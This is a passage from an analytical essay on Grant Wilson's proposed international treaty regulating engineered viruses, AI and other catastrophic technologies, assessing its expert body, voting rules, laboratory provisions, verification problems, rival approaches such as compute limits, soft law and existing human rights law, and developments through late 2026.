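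Suppose that a failsafe costs a million dollars and would prevent a disaster that might kill a billion people, with a probability nobody knows. The worst outcome with the failsafe is a wasted million dollars, and the worst outcome without it is a billion deaths. Anyone who compares only the worst outcomes will buy the failsafe. But suppose that some kind of virus research could lead to a billion deaths, and that banning it could too, because a natural pandemic might arrive before there was a vaccine. Allowing the research and banning it then have the same worst outcome, so comparing worst outcomes gives no reason to choose one over the other.

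Sunstein's objection therefore does little to weaken Wilson's rule about modest costs, but it seriously weakens the case for the ban on viruses without vaccines. It matters less for the oil robots, since losing one way of finding oil would not be a catastrophe. The idea of buying an option supports some of Wilson's less dramatic proposals, such as a register of dangerous laboratories, which costs little and would let a regulator act quickly if a threat appeared.

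### The body of experts

The body of experts would have "general regulatory authority" over the dangerous technologies in every member state. Wilson compares it to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces regulations under powers Congress has given it. The body could require permits and impact statements, set laboratory safety rules, ban a technology outright and punish violators even if they had caused no harm. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and civil society representatives from around the world. The civil society members would tell the others what level of risk the public considered acceptable.

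The EPA works inside one country, where the courts can enforce its decisions and Congress can change its powers. Hardly any international body has comparable authority over private companies and laboratories, and the comparison with the EPA leaves out this large difference.

Wilson expects states to want some control over the experts. In the academic paper, a majority or two-thirds of the parties could override their decisions. In the popular version, Wilson writes that countries would want "veto power", but doesn't make clear whether each country would have its own. If each did, the body could not stop a member from building what it wanted.

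The experts could also propose changes to the treaty, including extending it to a new technology. A simple or two-thirds majority of the parties could then make the change binding on all of them. Wilson's model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and he is right that its members can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), makes such decisions binding on all members, but allows a vote only if attempts at consensus fail. It also requires a majority among developing countries and another among the rest. The original version, in UNEP's *Article 2*, instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption, so that many countries with low consumption could not outvote the largest consumers. Wilson mentions neither the separate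 majorities nor the consumption requirement.

This procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. The original text had a clause that let additions take effect after a two-thirds vote, but the consolidated text no longer has it. Adding a chemical now requires an amendment under the Vienna Convention, the protocol's parent treaty. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes earlier amendments that followed this route. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016, for example, the members agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration, but the United States did not ratify the change until 2022.

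CITES is closer to what Wilson wants. Two-thirds of the members voting can add a species to Appendix I or II, and the decision takes effect after 90 days without ratification. But a member can opt out during those 90 days, and the others then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. Opt-outs may be tolerable in wildlife trade, but they would defeat the purpose of a rule on engineered viruses. States joining Wilson's treaty would therefore have to give a majority more power over them than they did in either of the treaties he used as models.

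### Courts and the public

Wilson also wants to change how courts treat scientific evidence. American federal judges often apply the *Daubert* test, which considers, among other things, whether a theory is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. He argues that claims about improbable catastrophes tend to fail this test, because few scientists expect the disaster and the claims cannot be tested safely.

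Wilson offers two solutions. States could set up "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions even if they were untestable. Alternatively, an international court could hear complaints from ordinary citizens, as the European Court of Human Rights does, and take over enforcement from the experts. Either way, the judges would preferably be lawyers who understood science. For some activities, the developer would have to show that there was no unacceptable risk.

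Wilson is wrong to treat a catastrophe and the theory behind it as equally untestable. Nobody can safely test whether a black hole would swallow the Earth, but physicists could use cosmic rays and neutron stars to check the theory that the collider might produce a dangerous one. A court that had to weigh untestable opinions would hear many bad ones and have no good way to distinguish them from sound ones. Appointing judges with scientific training is a better idea, and it doesn't require weaker rules of evidence.

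Wilson gives the public an unusually large role. A special body would organise events around the world and pass the views it collected to the experts, who would have to consider them. The experts would also invite public comments before major decisions, unless the matter was urgent. Campaign groups could attend the members' meetings as observers. CITES already admits qualified groups as non-voting observers unless a third of the members present object. States and companies would have to report on their work, and governments would have to actively distribute the information.

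Wilson's reason is that experts alone cannot decide which hazards are acceptable, because the question is partly moral. But people in different countries may give different answers, as they have about genetically modified crops. Wilson wants roughly uniform standards, so somebody would have to overrule some of those answers.

### Scientists, laboratories and publications

Scientists would have to train in the dangers of their field and follow a code of conduct. National organisations modelled on American bar associations would discipline scientists who broke the rules, and scientists would have to report colleagues and superiors who did so. The rules would apply equally to government and private research.

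Laboratories whose work exceeded a certain level of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated experiments and open their records to international inspectors. Wilson cites as a precedent a 2002 American law that requires food companies to register with the Food and Drug Administration. Laboratories with the most dangerous engineered pathogens would need the highest level of containment. He proposes fining laboratories that break the rules, making governments pay for damage caused by their poor regulation, and limiting the number of laboratories to what regulators could oversee. He also borrows a proposal from the Harvard biologist George Church that DNA-printing machines should have licences, electronic locators and software that blocks dangerous sequences.

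These are the most practical provisions in the treaty, because they deal with weaknesses that the bird flu case exposed. Advance notice is particularly valuable, since it would let regulators object before a new virus existed. But the United States rejected international inspection in the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention.

A committee under the body of experts would decide when the risks of publishing a finding outweighed the benefits. Scientists could still publish, but would have to leave out sensitive details. Wilson cites Kurzweil and Joy, who in 2005 criticised the American government for releasing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Redaction works only if the details stay secret, and Wilson doesn't explain how other scientists would get them if they needed to check the results or develop a vaccine.

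Most of these measures suit biology much better than AI. Wilson suggests firewalls for some laboratories, as well as the failsafe on weapons, but he does not explain what would count as a regulated AI experiment or how an inspector would recognise one.

### Routes to a treaty

Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, compared the organisations that might produce such a treaty.

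| Organisation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only countries and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda |
| UN Economic and Social Council | A broad remit and more than 3,500 affiliated non-governmental groups | Only countries can propose treaty text, and it has less influence on treaties |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Existing work on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Only one treaty so far, a tight budget, and no mandate for AI |
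| UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation | Extensive work on the ethics of technology | A preference for non-binding agreements |
| OECD, a group of developed economies | Scientific and economic influence | Only 34 members at the time |
| UN Environment Programme | Experience with environmental treaties | Engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its mandate |

They thought the best option was perhaps a new international body, which would first study the technologies and later draft a treaty. It could bring in experts, campaign groups and several existing organisations. One of their templates is the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which drafted CITES. (They write that a UN conference in Stockholm adopted CITES in 1972, but states concluded it in Washington in March 1973.)

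Another of their examples, the UN Forum on Forests, is less encouraging. The Economic and Social Council created the forum, which they describe as aiming for a legal framework. It adopted a non-binding agreement in 2007, but no forest treaty has followed. A new body would also need an existing organisation or an international conference to create it, so its supporters would first have to persuade governments.

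Wilson's doubts about the WHO need some revision. In May 2025 its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, so the 2003 tobacco convention is no longer the only treaty negotiated there. Wilson also overlooked the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind every WHO member that does not opt out. The WHO therefore looks like a more plausible home for rules on engineered viruses than it did in 2013. However, its money problems have grown since the United States, long its largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave. The Pandemic Agreement also does not bring AI within a public health mandate, so the WHO remains an unlikely sponsor for a single treaty on all three technologies.

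## Objections, rival approaches and the article's influence

It might be easier to find a sponsor for the treaty than to get states to obey it. Baum told Wilson that states have a "great incentive" to develop these technologies despite any limits. A treaty could even strengthen that incentive, because every government knows that any of them can secretly continue while its rivals stop and gain a lead it would never have had in an open race.

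Wilson conceded that the problem was "very difficult". He thought that getting every country to agree would be a great start, though it would probably take massive public pressure, which he considered inevitable once the ethics of the new technologies became a global debate. After that, much would depend on how the treaty was drafted. He argued that specific duties work better than vague ones, and that a treaty needs strong deterrents and a good way of settling disputes. He cited the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a model and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example of weak deterrents.

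Wilson is right about specific duties, because a government can go on denying that it has broken a vague promise. His trade comparison is much weaker. A tariff is public, and the exporting country it hurts has good reason to complain and can retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions. A laboratory can be kept secret, though, and trade retaliation is little use once a pandemic has started. The WTO's system also turned out to depend on its most powerful member. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear a case. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing.

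Baum and Wilson add that once nearly every state had joined a treaty, other states could impose sanctions on violators, as the Security Council does over nuclear weapons. But the council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and some of them are among the states most likely to lead in these technologies.

### Verification

None of this explains how anyone would know if a state was cheating. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a reprint of a 2019 report, compare two similar treaties. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, a budget of around €70 million a year and a system of inspections, while the ban on biological weapons had three staff and no inspections. Nearly every state has joined both treaties, so the wide membership that Wilson stresses does not produce verification by itself.

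Some lawyers doubted that inspectors could police AI at all. Castel and Castel, in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, argued in 2016 that practically any engineer with a personal computer could work on banned weapons in secret, and that bans on superintelligence would also be hard to monitor. They preferred joint development by all members of the United Nations. An international authority would license the work, and superintelligence would be the "common heritage of mankind", like the deep seabed. Sharing the result would reduce the incentive to cheat, but states that don't trust each other to obey a ban seem unlikely to share the most valuable technology they have. Their precedents, such as the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project, offered no comparable military advantage.

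Since then the most capable AI has come to depend on thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on that dependence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Wilson relied on in 2012. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which might take decades.

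The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a system. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the authorities would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two models available in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four or five times as many operations as the upper limit. Governments would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones with the help of their intelligence agencies, and inspect the sites that use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

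These rules support each other fairly well. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them need roughly two years to reach the upper limit, which gives inspectors time to find them. But they need only about a week to reach the lower limit, so the owner of a small legal cluster could do some unapproved training.

Scher and colleagues are less convincing on research. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the treaty would also have to stop dangerous research. Inspectors would look for it through interviews and whistleblowers, but a few people with a good idea would be much harder to find than a data centre.

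The draft also differs from Wilson's on who decides. He wanted a majority of states to be able to bind the rest, while this draft gives control to an executive council that begins with only the United States and China. This arrangement is probably more realistic. The two countries could pressure smaller ones through sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. But if one of the two caught the other cheating, its main remedy would be to restart its own programme.

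The proposal has costs that its authors admit, including lost benefits from AI, the surrender of America's lead and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. Verification would let states check on their rivals, which answers the part of Baum's objection that Wilson left open, but it would not make a superpower want the treaty. The need for verification also counts against a single treaty for all three technologies, because biology has no equivalent of the advanced chip. The equipment that could make a dangerous virus is in ordinary laboratories everywhere.

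### Global or national control

Even a treaty that states obeyed could be a mistake. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that supporters of global governance overstate the benefits of cooperation and overlook its dangers. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, takes his title from the story in Genesis in which God halts the building of a tower to heaven by dividing people's language, a division he thinks was good for them.

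He first questions feasibility, since countries have different interests even when a threat is global, and those with the most to gain from AI or nanotechnology are the least likely to give up control of it. He then questions whether experts would think well inside one large institution, since experts in a group tend to converge on the same view and their superiors seldom reward dissent. As an example, he points out that very few American analysts in the 1980s saw that the Soviet Union might soon collapse.

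Separate efforts also protect against error. If ten teams work independently on a problem and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Lerner thinks the chance would be considerably lower if all their members worked together.

The same calculation weakens Lerner's argument when the task is to prevent an accident. If ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one of them does so is also about 65 per cent, and one release is enough to start a pandemic. Lerner's examples of national achievement are mostly searches for a solution, such as the Moon landing and NASA's work on finding asteroids. The Manhattan Project, another of his examples, gave the United States an atomic bomb before Germany had one, but it also created the danger of nuclear war.

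Lerner's political argument is a stronger objection to Wilson's proposal. Voters can remove a national government, but nobody can say exactly which electorate a global regulator would answer to. A body strong enough to enforce its rules everywhere, and convinced that it was saving humanity, might override anyone who disagreed. Lerner warns against exaggerating this danger, but he wants it weighed as a possible global catastrophe in its own right.

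Baum and Wilson partly agree, accepting that only an extremely intrusive system of surveillance could watch every decision by every researcher, and that such a system might itself lead to a catastrophe. Wilson's plan would let a majority of states overrule the experts and let the public comment on their decisions, but those safeguards are weak for a body with power to ban a technology in every country. Lerner's argument is a good reason to give an international regulator narrow powers over containment and leave the search for vaccines and safer AI to competing teams.

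### Soft law or a binding treaty

Wilson is inconsistent about soft law (international commitments with no legal force), the main alternative to a binding treaty. He doubts that scientists will give up rewarding experiments that no law forbids, but later recommends voluntary guidelines for AI, modelled on those that biologists drafted for genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

Baum and Wilson thought it prudent to begin with soft law when countries were unlikely to accept anything stronger. States could build the voluntary rules into a treaty once they had the political will. Many governments had what the two men called treaty fatigue. Wilson and Baum explained elsewhere that some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, while some rich ones dislike international law or do not want to spend more on it. A voluntary code requires less of both groups,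 and its drafters can revise it without another round of ratifications.

But they doubted that soft law could give enough protection against a catastrophe, and the bird flu case supports that doubt. The American biosecurity board could only advise, and the virus already existed by the time it did. Soft law may still lead to a treaty. States began with non-binding measures on the ozone layer and later made binding ones. According to an account that Lerner quotes, the change came after members of the European Union "were convinced of the benefits". That suggests voluntary rules become binding when governments already want them to, so starting with soft law does not remove the need for political will.

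Wilson and Baum thought this political will might come from relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe. People who work in the field seem to expect that it will take a catastrophe. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people in governments, international bodies, campaign groups and companies who all dealt with AI or biotechnology. Several said that better rules usually had to wait for a disaster. A UN official responsible for health security, speaking about pandemics in early 2020, warned that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample is small and the researchers found it partly through their own contacts, but it included some very senior people. Waiting for a disaster may work for moderate dangers, but it cannot work for human extinction.

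### New law or existing law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even without a new treaty, because AI might cause human extinction. If they are right, Wilson's statement that AI is "essentially unregulated at international law" needs qualifying.

The first of the argument's two steps is that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment. Its best-known wording, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, forbids governments to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further by linking precaution to a state's duty of due diligence, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

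The second step uses the right to life. Human rights treaties protect this right, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats it as also binding on states outside those treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or reservoir near people's homes, with rules that cover licensing and supervision. A government would therefore have to regulate private AI companies, although human rights law does not bind the companies directly. It would also owe this duty to people abroad if a threat from its territory might harm them.

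Druzin and his co-authors cite considerable legal authority against their own argument. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. One scholar they cite limits the principle to the environment. In some cases about threats to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to life.

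They cite *Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, to show that a threat need not be imminent, but the case supports them less than it seems to. The Human Rights Committee did consider harm that was ten to fifteen years away. However, it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence.

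The duty may exist, but enforcing it would be harder still, because it would be difficult to bring the United States or China, which lead in AI, before a body that could apply it. Neither country has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and neither is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. China has also signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty the committee monitors.

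The argument therefore fills only part of the gap Wilson identified. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take, and the cases they rely on let each state choose its own means. Wilson made the same complaint about the biodiversity convention. Existing law also falls short of what he wants on the burden of proof. He would require developers to answer any reasonable concern, but in a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden. A state that wanted Wilson's rule for AI would still have to negotiate it.

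### The article's influence

Later authors have made little visible use of Wilson's article. Wilson himself uses it most fully, in his work with Baum. They cite it for the claim that existing treaties fall short, and their pages on those treaties largely summarize it. This self-citation shows how the argument developed, but it is not evidence that the article influenced others.

Nathan and Hyams twice cite a work by Wilson that, from their description, is almost certainly this article. They first list it among proposals for governing catastrophic risk, as a suggestion that states could use existing elements of international law. This is only partly right, since Wilson borrows the precautionary principle from existing treaties but wants a new treaty. They later include it in a note on studies that map the gaps in current rules. Both citations are made in passing, and their interviews and findings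 don't depend on his work.

Similar proposals do not show that Wilson's article was influential. Castel and Castel also want an international authority over a dangerous technology, but they do not cite Wilson, and the idea predates his article. Rhodes and Kemp found only a handful of studies on whether international law could cope with catastrophic risks, so Wilson was early in a very small field. There is no good evidence that any government has used his draft.

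### What states had agreed by late 2026

According to Rhodes and Kemp, in 2019 no international law directly governed the development of AI as capable as humans. The main change since then is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is open to countries outside Europe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it among recent efforts that many researchers consider insufficient.

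The convention is meant to be binding, and Wilson had no such agreement to cite in 2012. But it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence and most research. Its members must consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with those values. It does not limit how powerful a system may be or provide for inspectors.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI. The panel summarises evidence but may not tell states what to do, and its remit excludes military uses. It could supply the shared assessment of risk that Wilson wanted from his proposed body of experts, but it has none of the powers he wanted that body to have.

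In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments had not reached such an agreement.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed American legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block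 risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Wilson expected that a looming danger and public pressure would create the political will for a treaty. Many of the people who build AI are convinced of the danger and have asked for limits on their own products, which is unusual for an industry. But they are not the general public, and they addressed their most detailed demands to a single government. Neither the United States nor China has offered to accept limits that the other could verify.
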